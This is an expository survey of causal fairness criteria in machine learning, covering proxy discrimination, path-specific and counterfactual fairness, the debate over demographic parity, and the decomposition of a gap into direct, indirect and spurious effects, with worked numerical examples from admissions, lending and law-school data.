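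The theorem includes the word "generally" because data can sometimes settle the question if we assume faithfulness, meaning that every independence between variables reflects a missing arrow and not several influences that happen to cancel. The two scenarios violate this assumption because Hardt and colleagues chose numbers that make the influences cancel exactly. Kilbertus and colleagues argue that such cancellation arises naturally when people design predictors. Someone trying to build a fair predictor may make influences cancel on purpose.

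Their other definition, proxy discrimination, reverses the burden of proof. It accepts any path from group to prediction unless the path passes through a variable that the analyst has named as a proxy. Kilbertus and colleagues introduced it partly because no experiment can assign people a race or sex, while an employer can easily change the name on an application. A predictor shows no proxy discrimination if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy P,

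P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

so that setting the proxy to a different value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged.

For linear models, they showed how to achieve this. Suppose a lender knows a rating of each applicant's neighbourhood, P, and a credit score, X, which depends partly on the neighbourhood:

P = α_P A + N_P

X = α_X A + βP + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

N_P and N_X are background factors, and α_P, α_X and β are the strengths of the causal influences. The lender chooses the weights λ_P and λ_X. The method has three steps.

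1. Intervene on the proxy by replacing its equation with P = p.
2. Substitute the equation for X into R, which gives R = (λ_P + λ_X β)p + λ_X(α_X A + N_X).
3. Choose weights that make p disappear, so λ_P = −λ_X β.

If β = 0.5 and λ_X = 2, then λ_P = −1, and the lender should use R = 2X − P. Raising the neighbourhood rating by 4 raises the credit score by 2. The higher credit score adds 4 to R and the higher rating subtracts 4, so R stays the same.

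Deleting the rating would not work, because with R = 2X the same change in neighbourhood would still raise the prediction by 4. The lender therefore has to use the proxy to cancel its influence. This definition still allows group to affect the prediction through the arrow from A to X.

The lender also needs to know the causal effect β, and comparing credit scores across neighbourhoods may give the wrong number because group influences both. Suppose α_P, α_X and the variances of A and N_P are all 1. A regression of X on P alone gives a slope of 1, twice the true effect. A lender using this slope would choose R = 2X − 2P, which penalises people for living in highly rated neighbourhoods. Adding A to the regression would correct the slope, provided A is the only common cause of P and X.

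A similar calculation removes unresolved discrimination, but the prediction then has to use A, with a weight of −λ_X α_X. If the lender is not allowed to use A, it has to drop X, which also removes any acceptable influence that X carries. Kilbertus and colleagues did not test their methods on real data.

### Constraining the effect or correcting the person

Nabi and Shpitser let the analyst forbid any set of paths whose effect can be calculated. They describe a construction company whose applicants take a strength test. Sex influences both the test result and how much having children affects a career. They argue that the company may consider strength but should not penalise women for having children. For an accounting job, the path through a fitness test would be unacceptable too.

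Their method fits a statistical model that makes the observed data as likely as possible, on condition that

lower limit ≤ effect along the forbidden paths ≤ upper limit

The result describes what they call a "fair world", as close as possible to the real one. All predictions should come from that world.

They tried this on ProPublica's COMPAS data, predicting who would reoffend from race, prior convictions, age and gender. They treated the path from race through prior convictions as fair and the direct path as unfair. In an ordinary model, changing race from white to Black along the direct path multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.3. They then required this factor to be between 0.95 and 1.05.

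| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 67.8% |
| Direct effect constrained | 66.4% |
| Race deleted | 64.0% |

The constraint reduced accuracy less than deleting race did. But Nabi and Shpitser treated the path through prior convictions as acceptable only as an illustration. If heavier policing has led to more convictions of Black defendants, the model still uses those convictions.

New applicants come from the unfair world, so for variables that the constrained model has changed, Nabi and Shpitser average over the values an applicant might have in the fair world instead of using the applicant's own. On the Adult data, they restricted both the direct effect of sex on income and its effect through marital status. Accuracy fell from 82% to 72%, lower than the 76% a model gets by predicting a low income for everyone. They considered some loss of information unavoidable, because a prediction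 that makes the best possible use of everything known about an applicant would be discriminatory.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, argued that much of this loss was avoidable. They correct the affected variables for each person instead of averaging over them. In the simplest case,

corrected value = recorded value − effect of group along the unfair path

Suppose unequal training lowers women's average score on a work test from 70 to 60. Chiappa and Gillam's method adds 10 points to each woman's score, so a 65 becomes a 75 and a 55 becomes a 65, and the employer can still see which woman did better. Nabi and Shpitser's averaging would give both women the same prediction if they were otherwise alike. Feldman and colleagues' repair also preserves such rankings, but it changes every feature that differs between groups, whereas Chiappa and Gillam's method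 changes only those on unfair paths.

The correction assumes the model describes the effect of group accurately. If it doesn't, the part of the score it attributes to the individual will still contain information about group. Chiappa and Gillam therefore used neural networks to estimate the individual part and penalised any difference in its distribution between groups, as Louizos and colleagues had done in their fair autoencoder.

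They tested this on the six Berkeley departments. Since the real data showed little sign of a direct effect against women, they altered the records to favour men. A model that used both sex and department predicted the altered decisions with 71.6% accuracy, partly by reproducing the added bias. A model that used only the fair path, through department, reached 67.9%. Their method reached 67.1%, so it lost less than a percentage point of legitimate accuracy.

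On the Adult data, the corrected predictions were about 80% accurate after 8,000 training steps but only 74% after 20,000. The penalty can therefore also remove useful information, and the analyst has to decide when to stop training.

### Is department choice acceptable?

Under all of these definitions, a decision is unfair only if group membership affects it through an unacceptable causal route. A gap in approvals is not unfair in itself, and neither is a feature that reveals group membership. Someone has to judge which routes are acceptable before calculating anything, and people who agree on the data and the causal graph can still disagree about that judgment.

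Chiappa and Gillam wrote that the effect of sex through department choice "is not unfair". Kilbertus and colleagues used department choice as their example of a resolving variable. The main definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) rules out every path from group to prediction, but the paper also includes a version that exempts chosen paths, with an example adapted from Berkeley.

Bickel and colleagues cleared the admissions committees but traced the gap to unequal treatment earlier in the education system, which influenced the departments women applied to. They wrote that women are "shunted by their socialization and education" towards fields that are more crowded and less well funded, produce fewer completed degrees and often lead to worse jobs. The departments that were easier to enter tended to require more mathematics, and schools had not prepared girls and boys equally in that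 subject.

The arrow from sex to department also combines different reasons for choosing a department. One woman may choose English because she loves it, another because her school discouraged her from taking mathematics, and a third because she has heard that the engineering faculty treats women badly. In the last case, the engineering department has itself caused the shortage of women, and treating department choice as a resolving variable would excuse the department. A more detailed graph could separate these reasons, but Berkeley's records contained only sex, department and decision.

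The arrow from department to admission needs a justification too, because the university decides how many places each department can fund. If it spends less on fields because women study them, the path is unfair even if every woman freely chose her field.

*A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness* (2019) considers the case where the influence of sex on department choice is also unfair. The prediction then has to use a department value corrected to remove that influence. In the example of machismatics and social warfare, this would raise the admission rate for women from 38.5% to 45.5%, so about 45 more women would be admitted.

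It is less clear what a university should do with that result. A place in machismatics is no use to someone who wants to study social warfare. If social warfare admitted the 45 extra women itself, it would accept 43% of women and 33% of men, creating a direct effect of sex where there had been none. The university could instead fund 100 more places in social warfare, so that it admitted half of its applicants, as machismatics does. Men and women would then have the same overall chance of admission without either department treating them differently.

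## 2017 onward: would the prediction change if the person's group had been different?

Path-specific definitions require someone to approve or reject each route by which group membership can affect a decision. *Counterfactual Fairness*, by Matt Kusner, Joshua Loftus, Chris Russell and Ricardo Silva, starts from a stricter rule. It calls a prediction about a person fair if the prediction would have been the same had the person belonged to a different group and everything that depends on group membership changed accordingly. Under this rule, any influence of group membership on the prediction counts as unfair, even if it passes through schools, neighbourhoods or jobs.

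Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for everyone with features x in group a,

P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y and every other group a′. Here Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) is the prediction the person would get if their group were a′ and their background factors U stayed the same. Both sides condition on the person's actual record, because the record is the evidence about U.

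### Abduction, action and prediction

Suppose a college tests its applicants, and worse schooling costs members of group 1 ten points:

X = U − 10A

An applicant from group 1 scores 60. Pearl's method for finding out what she would have scored in group 0 has three steps.

1. Abduction: use her record to work out her background factors. Since 60 = U − 10, her U is 70.
2. Action: set A to 0 and leave the other equations alone.
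3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on A. Her score becomes 70 − 0 = 70.

If the college uses the score as its prediction and admits people above 65, it rejects her but would have admitted her if she had been in group 0. If it uses U instead, its prediction is 70 for either group.

The college cannot see U, but it can calculate U as X + 10A, so it has to use A to be fair. Two applicants who both score 60, one from each group, then get different predictions: 60 for the applicant from group 0 and 70 for the applicant from group 1. This does not violate the definition, which compares each person with their own counterfactual, not with other people who have the same score. Situation testing on the recorded scores would count it as discrimination against group 0.

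The record often fits more than one value of U. If the test score also depends on luck, a score of 60 could come from a U of 65, 70 or 75. Abduction gives a probability for each, so the definition compares probabilities rather than single values.

A weaker rule would require only that the average effect of group on the prediction be zero. Kusner and colleagues rejected it because opposite effects on different people can cancel out, as they can with the natural direct effect.

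### The red car

Deleting race from the data can create unfairness where there was none. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one racial group like red cars more than other people do, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. The graph is

A → X ← U → Y

where X is the preference for red cars, U is aggressiveness and Y is the accident rate. An insurer that charges more for red cars will overcharge careful drivers from that group.

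To put numbers on this, let X = 2A + U and Y = U, with groups of equal size and a variance of 1 for U. If the insurer leaves out race and fits a line that predicts accidents from X alone, the slope is

Cov(X, Y) / Var(X) = 1 / (4 × 0.25 + 1) = 0.5

Belonging to group 1 raises a driver's X by 2 and so raises the predicted accident rate by 1, although the true rate is the same. If the insurer includes race, the best fit is Ŷ = X − 2A, which equals U and does not change with group. For any linear model of this form, with X = αA + βU and Y = γU, the regression on both variables gives

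(γ/β)X − (αγ/β)A = γU

Including race is not always enough. In another of their examples, a city predicts arrests from where people live. Neighbourhoods with more police produce more arrests, so the graph also has an arrow from X to Y. If Y = U + 0.5X, with X as before, then Y = 1.5U + A. A regression on X and A will reproduce this exactly, including the unfair A term. To predict fairly, the city would have to keep only the part that depends on U.

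### Building a fair predictor

A descendant of A is any variable that A influences, directly or through other variables. A predictor that uses only non-descendants of A is always counterfactually fair. Abduction gives the same distribution for U on both sides of the definition, because both sides condition on the same record. The action step then changes only A, which is not a direct or indirect cause of any non-descendant W. So for every possible value of U, W is the same whether A is set to a or to a′. The same is true of any function of non-descendants, so the distribution of the prediction does not change.

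Background factors are non-descendants of A by definition, since nothing in the model causes them. A fair predictor doesn't have to use only non-descendants, however. The expression X + 10A uses both A and its descendant X, but is still fair because A's direct effect cancels its effect through X.

Kusner and colleagues described three levels of assumptions for finding usable inputs.

- Level 1 uses only recorded features that A does not influence. The analyst needs to know which features those are and nothing else about the causal model, but with attributes such as race and sex there may be none.
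- Level 2 adds hidden background variables, such as a student's knowledge, that influence the recorded features with some randomness. The analyst has to justify these variables from knowledge of the subject.
- Level 3 gives an exact equation for each feature, for example X = f(A) + e, and uses the leftover part e as an input. This extracts the most information and needs the strongest assumptions.

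Their algorithm takes the causal model as given. For each person in the training data, it draws many possible values of U from the distribution of U given that person's record. It then trains a predictor of Y on these values and any recorded non-descendants. For a new applicant, it averages the predictions over many draws of U.

Experiments could not confirm the equations behind a counterfactual, even if they covered every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same results. Kusner and colleagues therefore described the untestable parts of such a model as conjectures that analysts should revise when new evidence contradicts them.

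In *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024) worked out the most accurate fair predictor when U is independent of group and can be calculated exactly from the features and group. It averages an unconstrained model's predictions for the person and for their counterfactual version, weighted by the sizes of the groups. Suppose the college's best model gives a 50% chance of graduating to the applicant who scored 60, and a 70% chance to someone in group 0 who scored 70. If the groups are equally large, the fair prediction for both is 60%.

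For a numerical outcome, the unavoidable increase in average squared error is the variance of A multiplied by the average squared gap between the two predictions. If the variance were 0.25 and the gap were 0.2 for everyone, the increase would be 0.25 × 0.2² = 0.01. The formula also gives a useful idea of scale for yes-or-no outcomes. Zhou and colleagues calculated how small errors in the counterfactuals affect fairness. If the counterfactuals are off by at most 3 test points, and each point changes the model's prediction by at most 0.02, then changing a person's group will change the supposedly fair prediction by at most 0.06 on average.

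### Predicting law school grades

Kusner and colleagues tried their method on a Law School Admission Council survey of 21,790 students at 163 US law schools. They predicted first-year grades from race, sex, earlier grades (GPA) and scores on the LSAT entrance exam. They believed that race and sex influenced all the grades and LSAT scores, which ruled out level 1.

For level 2, they assumed that a hidden variable K, the student's knowledge, influences GPA, LSAT and first-year grades, and that race and sex also influence all three. For GPA, the equation is

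GPA = b + w_K K + w_R R + w_S S + noise

where R is race, S is sex and the weights come from the data. They assumed that K has the same distribution whatever a student's race or sex. This is a version of Friedler and colleagues' "we're all equal", and it attributes every average difference in scores between groups to the influence of race and sex, and none to differences in knowledge.

For level 3, they predicted each student's GPA and LSAT score from race and sex alone, then used the residuals (the differences between the actual and predicted values) to predict first-year grades. They trained each predictor on 80% of the students and tested it on the rest. The table gives the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical size of a mistake.

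| Predictor | Inputs | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | GPA, LSAT, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | GPA and LSAT | 0.894 |
| Fair, level 2 | Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, level 3 | Residuals of GPA and LSAT | 0.918 |

To test fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the level 2 model was true. They used it to generate data for students with their actual race and sex, then with a different race or sex, and compared the predicted grades. The full predictor's results changed with race but hardly with sex, because sex had little influence on GPA or LSAT in the fitted model. The unaware predictor's results changed less.

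This test measures how unfair the ordinary predictors would be if the level 2 model were correct. It can't show that the model is correct, and a predictor based on the model's K passes automatically. Kusner and colleagues defended this approach as normal practice in causal machine learning, where researchers first check how a method works on limited data when its assumptions hold.

Some of those assumptions can be checked against real data. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) repeated the study in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* and tested whether the estimated background factors had the same distribution across four groups defined by race and sex. Level 2 knowledge passed this test, but the level 3 residuals failed it, and the differences for LSAT were far too large to be due to chance. So the model behind the more accurate of the two fair predictors is wrong in at least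 one respect.

Rosenblatt and Witter also ranked 40 Black men by the grades that the two fair models predicted, and the order at level 2 was very different from the order at level 3. Silva (2024) replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* that this was to be expected, since the models use different information and law school grades are hard to predict. That explains the difference, but an applicant's chances would still depend heavily on which untestable model the school chose.

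### Why a fair autoencoder is not enough

Louizos and colleagues' fair autoencoder uses a penalty to make the distribution of its hidden variable similar in both groups. Kusner and colleagues argued that this similarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for counterfactual fairness.

It is unnecessary because, if the model correctly describes how group and background factors produce the features, its estimates of U need no further adjustment. It is also insufficient. Suppose U is spread symmetrically around zero, and X = U in group 0 but X = −U in group 1. X then has the same distribution in both groups, so an autoencoder can use X as its hidden variable and incur no penalty. But someone with a U of 2 has an X of 2 in group 0 and −2 in group 1, so a prediction based on X would change with their group.

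### Is it just demographic parity?

In that case, any prediction based on X satisfies demographic parity, whether or not it is counterfactually fair. Rosenblatt and Witter nevertheless argued that the two definitions are basically equivalent, which would mean that a simpler method could achieve the same result without a causal model.

They first showed that counterfactual fairness implies demographic parity if U is independent of A:

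P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a)

= P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | A = a′) = P(Ŷ = y | A = a′)

The first step averages the definition of counterfactual fairness over everyone in group a. The second holds because U has the same distribution in both groups, and the third holds because setting a person's group to a′ changes nothing if they are already in a′.

Bhadane and colleagues proved the same implication for the Berkeley admissions graph without hidden common causes. Therefore, although the departments of machismatics and social warfare each admit men and women at the same rate, their admissions would be unfair unless the analyst exempts the path through department choice.

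Silva, who co-wrote the original definition, accepted the implication for the simplest graphs but not in general. The definition lets a predictor use causes of the protected attribute. For example, because disability is more common among older people, a lender that looks only at age would approve disabled and non-disabled people at different rates, even though it would make the same decision about each person with or without a disability. Kusner and colleagues had suggested that if using such a cause seems wrong, the analyst should probably add it to the protected attributes.

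The opposite claim caused more trouble. Rosenblatt and Witter argued that any predictor with demographic parity becomes counterfactually fair after a trivial change. They treated the prediction as the background factor U and defined a new predictor that returns U. Demographic parity makes this U independent of group. Changing the group does not change U, so the new predictor satisfies the definition of counterfactual fairness. The argument depends on being free to choose the causal model.

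Silva objected that a number can be called a background factor without being one, and that nothing in the argument shows a real person would have kept the same number in another group. Suppose test scores average 70 in group 0 and 60 in group 1, and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 in each. The college predicts success from each applicant's standard score, the number of standard deviations above their own group's average. These predictions have the same distribution in both groups, so they satisfy demographic parity.

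A group 1 applicant who scores 80 has a standard score of 2. Her standard score had she been in group 0 depends on ρ, the correlation between the scores people would get in one group and the scores the same people would get in the other. If ρ is 1, as in the equation X = U − 10A, it would also have been 2, and the prediction is fair. If ρ is 0.5, the standard scores of applicants like her would have averaged 1 in group 0, with a standard deviation of 0.87. Nobody can observe the same person in both groups, so no data can reveal ρ, not even data from an experiment that assigned people to groups at random.

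Silva concluded that demographic parity implies counterfactual fairness only under strong causal assumptions, for example that the same background factor produces a person's score in every group. This seems right. Rosenblatt and Witter showed that someone can always invent a model in which a given predictor is fair, but a college that wants to treat its applicants fairly needs a model that describes them accurately.

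Their practical point is stronger, that a school that only wanted demographic parity would gain little from a causal model. One of their simple methods takes the rank of each person's predicted grade within their own group and gives them the predicted grade at that rank in the whole population, much like race-norming. In their version of the law school study, this method had an error of 0.921, compared with 0.908 for level 3 and 0.936 for level 2.

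### When other group criteria match

In *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, Anthis and Veitch (2023) considered three cases and argued that which group fairness criterion matches counterfactual fairness depends on how the data came to be biased.

| Source of bias | Example | Matching criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record more of one group's crimes | Demographic parity |
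| Selection on the outcome | Illness and group affect who gets a lab test | Equalized odds |
| Selection on the features | Finances and group affect who uses a bank | Calibration, for yes-or-no predictions |

In each case, a counterfactually fair predictor uses only features that a person's group does not influence. With measurement error, those features are unrelated to group, so the predictions are too. In the lab example, the features are related to group only because illness affects who gets tested, so predictions are unrelated to group among people with the same illness status. In the bank example, the features determine how likely a person is to repay, so once a prediction captures them, knowing the person's group does not help predict repayment.

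The results require that nothing else in the graph causes both group and the features, or both group and the outcome. They also require the link between group and outcome to be "purely spurious", meaning that once group is known, only features that group does not influence can help predict the outcome. This excludes cases where a group repays less because employers kept its members out of good jobs.

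The third assumption is faithfulness, which excludes Silva's standard scores because they subtract the group average to cancel the influence of group. Without this assumption, a predictor could meet the group criterion and still be counterfactually unfair.

The match with calibration also depends on the prediction keeping all the relevant detail. For example, a lender that approves people with different chances of repaying can fail predictive parity even if group did not influence anyone's approval.

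Anthis and Veitch also questioned whether fairness must reduce accuracy. They added a simulated protected attribute to the Adult census data and corrupted some of the labels. On the corrupted data, an ordinary predictor was 82.8% accurate and a counterfactually fair one was 77.0% accurate. On the original data, the fair predictor was more accurate, at 82.0% compared with 80.3%. Because they simulated the attribute, their assumptions held by design.

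### Parity among people of equal ability

Generali Lince, Gaucher and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport*, proved a narrower equivalence that is compatible with Silva's objection. Let V be a student's ability. Under their assumptions, a prediction is counterfactually fair exactly when it satisfies demographic parity among people with the same V:

the distribution of Ŷ given V = v and A = a is the same for every group a, at every v

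Generali Lince and colleagues assumed that ability is independent of group and that the analyst can calculate it exactly from the features and group. They also changed how the counterfactual treats luck. If a noisy neighbour disturbed a student's homework, the standard method keeps the disturbance when it changes the student's group, while theirs draws new luck. A person then carries only ability, and whatever it determines, into the other group. The analyst's choice of V therefore rules out any remaining unknown correlation by assumption.

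They compared their method with ordinary demographic parity on artificial data in which a feature rises with ability in one group and falls with ability in the other. The parity method, which equalised predictions between the whole groups, matched high values of the feature in one group with high values in the other, even though these indicated opposite levels of ability. It left a quarter of the original counterfactual unfairness. Their own method removed the unfairness, but its error was 18% higher than the parity method's.

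On the law school data, Generali Lince and colleagues used Kusner and colleagues' estimate of knowledge as V. Predicting from this estimate alone made the error 8.6% higher than an unconstrained model's. They kept more of the information in GPA and LSAT, which reduced the increase to 5.4% while still removing about 99% of the measured unfairness. The accuracy of that measurement depends on the estimate of knowledge.

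Ability may not be independent of group among the people in the data. Silva quotes an example from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic about a disability that halves the time a student can work. Disabled students who still apply to law school are probably exceptional. If their scores match those of other applicants, a model that assumes equal ability in both groups will estimate that the disability has no effect and rate the disabled students' ability as average.

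Silva replied that a counterfactually fair predictor can recognise such students. Suppose two applicants both score 60. The disabled applicant would have scored 80 without the disability, and the other would have scored 45 with it. A predictor that averages each person's two scores gives them 70 and 52.5. But the school can work out the 80 and the 45 only if it knows the disability's real effect, which it could not learn from the scores of applicants alone.

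### When the outcome itself reflects injustice

A perfect prediction always satisfies equalized odds, but it can fail counterfactual fairness. Kusner and colleagues imagined a lender that foresees every default. If prejudiced employers refuse to hire qualified workers from one group, some of those workers will default because they have no job. They would have repaid had they belonged to another group, so even a perfect forecast is unfair to them. A fair lender could use their qualifications, which prejudice did not influence, but not their employment.

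The lender would then predict only the part of repayment that a person's group does not influence. Kusner and colleagues argued that this makes the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity irrelevant. The conflict arises when base rates differ, and in their model this part of repayment is independent of group.

The definition does not distinguish between the three histories of the lending table, in which group 1 has lower recorded repayment because of exclusion from jobs, bad records or a preference for opening restaurants. If group membership influences savings, business plans and the choice of agency, the lender has to remove all three influences. Many people would agree with this for exclusion and bad records, but fewer would say that a lender must ignore the risk of a restaurant its owner freely chose to open. To allow for that risk, the analyst has to exempt the path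 through business plans, which again requires judging individual paths.

Exclusion can still harm people when a prediction ignores its effects. Silva considered a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against the owner's ethnic group. The prejudice makes the business more likely to fail, and a loan may leave the owner in debt. Silva called it fatalist to refuse the loan for that reason, because the owner might still succeed, and suggested that lenders first use an ordinary forecast to filter out extreme cases. Governments or charities could also share the losses, so that applicants do not bear the whole risk of a disadvantage they did not cause.

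Kusner and colleagues hoped that fairer lending to women would produce more successful businesses owned by women, which would gradually weaken customers' prejudice. They did not estimate how large this effect might be. Without that effect, or someone to share the losses, a bank that follows the definition will make more bad loans, and some of the borrowers it meant to help will default.

### Changing the background instead of the group

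All these methods imagine changing a person's group, but whether that makes sense for race or sex is disputed. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2022) formalizes another kind of counterfactual that avoids this question. It explains a different outcome by different background conditions, while all the causal equations stay the same. For example, a doctor might ask what would have had to be different for a patient not to fall ill. The paper offers this method for other tasks, not as a replacement for interventions.

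Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich applied the idea to fairness in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024). Loftus had also worked on the 2017 definition. They keep each person's protected attribute fixed and ask what else would have to be different for that person to get another result. In their example, a firm hires everyone in the majority group but hires people in the minority group only if their qualifications are above a threshold.

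Suppose qualifications follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and the threshold is 0. The firm has rejected a minority applicant with qualifications of −0.5. The calculation again has three steps.

1. Cross-world abduction: start from a distribution that links people's actual background conditions to possible alternatives. Update it with the applicant's record and with the imagined result, that the firm hires her.
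2. Marginalization: drop the actual conditions and keep the distribution of the alternatives.
3. Prediction: use the unchanged equations to calculate what her features would be under those alternatives.

If the rejected applicant could have had any qualifications found in the population, the firm would hire her only with those above 0, which average 0.8. It would hire a majority applicant with any qualifications, so theirs cover the whole bell curve and average 0. Bynum and colleagues call these distributions the applicants' opportunities, and one of their criteria requires groups to have equal opportunities for each result. They also measure effort, the distance between a person's actual features and the ones they would need. The rejected applicant needs at least 0.5 more, while a majority applicant with the same qualifications needs nothing more.

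An ordinary counterfactual would also expose this firm, which would have hired her if she had belonged to the majority. The two approaches differ more when past exclusion has lowered her qualifications. Kusner and colleagues' method then requires an estimate of the qualifications she would have had in the other group. With backtracking, the analyst starts from her actual qualifications and measures how much more qualified she would have to be for the firm to hire her.

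The analyst has to decide which features a person can change and how to measure the effort of changing them. If the analyst treats qualifications as fully changeable, a minority applicant who could not afford college appears to have the same opportunities as one who could. Bynum and colleagues let the analyst limit how far each person's features can change, but setting those limits requires knowing the person's circumstances.

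## 2018 onward: explaining a disparity and counting the cost of removing it

Pearl's direct and indirect effects cover only the part of a gap that group membership causes. Groups can also differ in ways that membership does not cause, such as age in Silva's example of disabled loan applicants. In 2018, Junzhe Zhang and Elias Bareinboim published a formula that divides the whole gap between two groups into direct, indirect and spurious effects. The spurious effect comes from differences like the one in age.

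### Three parts of a gap

Suppose a lender starts every applicant at a 50% chance of approval, adds 30 percentage points for a high income, and subtracts 20 for being over 60 and 10 for having a disability. Among non-disabled applicants (group 0), 60% have high incomes and 30% are over 60. If they had been disabled, 40% would have had high incomes. Among disabled applicants (group 1), 40% have high incomes and 70% are over 60.

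| | Approval rate |
|---|---|
| Group 0 as it is | 62% |
| Group 0 if the lender treated its members as disabled | 52% |
| Group 0 if disability had also lowered its members' incomes | 46% |
| Group 1 as it is | 38% |

Each step down the table removes one difference between the groups: the lender's treatment, then income, then age. In symbols, with Ŷ for the decision and M for the mediator (income),

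direct effect DE = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(0) = 1 | A = 0)

indirect effect IE = P(Ŷ(1, M(0)) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0)

spurious effect SE = P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 0) − P(Ŷ(1) = 1 | A = 1)

and the formula is

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1) − P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = DE − IE − SE

The formula subtracts IE and SE because they measure the change from group 1 to group 0, while DE measures the change from group 0 to group 1. Here it gives −10 − 6 − 8 = −24 points.

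An analyst can also start from group 1 and work up the table. The two versions agree in this example, but they can divide the gap differently if, say, the lender penalises disability only in people with low incomes.

A gap of zero does not mean that the three parts are zero. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, use a simple model of university admissions in which the gap between men and women is α + λβ. Here α is the advantage that departments give to men, λ is how much more often men apply to science, and β is how much easier science is to get into. If α = −λβ, the gap disappears. With λ = 0.2, β = 0.7 and α = −0.14, for example:

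| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Share who apply to science | 50% | 70% |
| Admitted to arts | 20% | 6% |
| Admitted to science | 90% | 76% |
| Admitted overall | 55% | 55% |

The university satisfies demographic parity, yet a man is 14 points less likely to be admitted than a woman who applies to the same department. If departments treated women as they treat men, they would admit 41% of women instead of 55%, so the direct effect (DE) is 41 − 55 = −14 points. If those women also chose departments as men do, the rate would return to 55%, so the indirect effect (IE) is also 41 − 55 = −14 points. Nothing else differs between the sexes, so the spurious effect (SE) is zero and the gap is −14 − (−14) = 0.

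Spurious effects can hide direct ones in the same way. *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions* (2020) gives a small example in which the direct effect lowers women's success rate by a sixth and the spurious effect raises it by a sixth.

### A standard graph for fairness

Drawing a full causal graph requires a lot of knowledge. Plečko and Bareinboim proposed a template, the standard fairness model, in which the analyst only has to sort the variables into four sets: the protected attribute, the outcome, the mediators that the attribute may influence, and the confounders that it does not influence but may be associated with. The model allows the attribute to influence the outcome directly or through the mediators, and the confounders to influence both the mediators and the outcome. The analyst does not need to know how the variables within a set affect one another.

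For the COMPAS data, they put age and sex among the confounders of race, and juvenile offences, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge among the mediators. Non-white defendants were 9 percentage points more likely to be classified as high risk, and an analyst can use the model to estimate how much of this gap comes from each source. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) uses the same three effects to study recidivism scores. The template assumes that no hidden factor influences two of the sets, apart from whatever links the attribute to the confounders, so Kruskal's objection to the Berkeley study also applies here.

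Plečko and Bareinboim say that a set of fairness measures should add up to the observed gap, and that each measure should be zero whenever its mechanism is absent. Zhang and Bareinboim's three effects meet both conditions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains that the direct effect is zero if there is no direct path from group to outcome, and that the other two effects are likewise zero when their own paths are absent. A non-zero effect is therefore evidence of a mechanism if the graph is right, but an effect can also be zero because opposite effects on different people cancel out.

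The framework classifies earlier criteria by the mechanism they measure and the people they average over. Pearl's natural direct effect, in its usual form, averages over the whole population, while Zhang and Bareinboim's direct effect averages over one group. Counterfactual fairness is much stricter because it covers every causal path and compares predictions for people who share the same record.

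Plečko and Bareinboim count both indirect and spurious effects towards disparate impact. They also proved that training a model to have no overall gap almost never controls the separate effects, because they only have to sum to zero, as in the admissions example.

### Two kinds of parity, path by path

Demographic parity requires predictions to be independent of group. Predictive parity, in the broad form that Plečko and Bareinboim use, requires that knowing the group adds no information about the outcome once the prediction is known. For scores, this is the same as calibration, which conflicts with demographic parity when base rates differ. In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), they proposed choosing between the two criteria for each causal path instead of for the whole prediction.

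The choice depends on business necessity, the legal idea that an employer or lender may use some information even if it disadvantages a group. Along a path that business necessity does not cover, group should have no effect on the prediction. Along a path that it does cover, group should affect the prediction exactly as much as it affects the real outcome:

average Ŷ(π(1)) − average Ŷ(π(0)) = average Y(π(1)) − average Y(π(0))

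where π(a) means that group is set to a along the path π and stays the same elsewhere.

Suppose the lender's table showed repayment rates instead of approval rates. If business necessity covers income and age but not disability itself, fair predictions should differ by 6 + 8 = 14 points between the groups. If it covers nothing, they should not differ at all, which is demographic parity. If it covers everything, they should differ by the full 24 points.

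Earlier path-specific methods restricted only the forbidden paths, so a lender could still exaggerate the importance of income. The new condition prevents this, but it does not remove the conflict between the two parities, because someone still has to decide what business necessity covers. It also applies to scores rather than decisions. *Mind the Gap* (2024) examines what happens when a decision-maker applies a cut-off. If one group has a 51% chance of repaying and the other 49%, a cut-off of 50% turns a legitimate difference of 2 percentage points into a gap of 100.

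### Training predictors under both constraints

Comparing two groups is awkward when the protected attribute is a number, such as age, because there are too many pairs of ages to compare. Edström, Barros and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning*, therefore used derivatives, which measure how fast the prediction changes as age changes. They first train an ordinary neural network and then adjust it to minimise

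prediction loss + λ₁ × forbidden effects + λ₂ × change in the allowed effects

The prediction loss and the change in the allowed effects are both relative to the original network. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each kind of unfairness matters.

Their simulations show why the last term is needed. In one, the outcome falls by 1 for each unit of the protected attribute and rises by 1 for each unit of two other features correlated with it. When they trained the network only to ignore the protected attribute, it reduced the effect of the other two features from 1 to about 0.5 each. It underestimated their legitimate contribution because it also used them to recover some information about the protected attribute.

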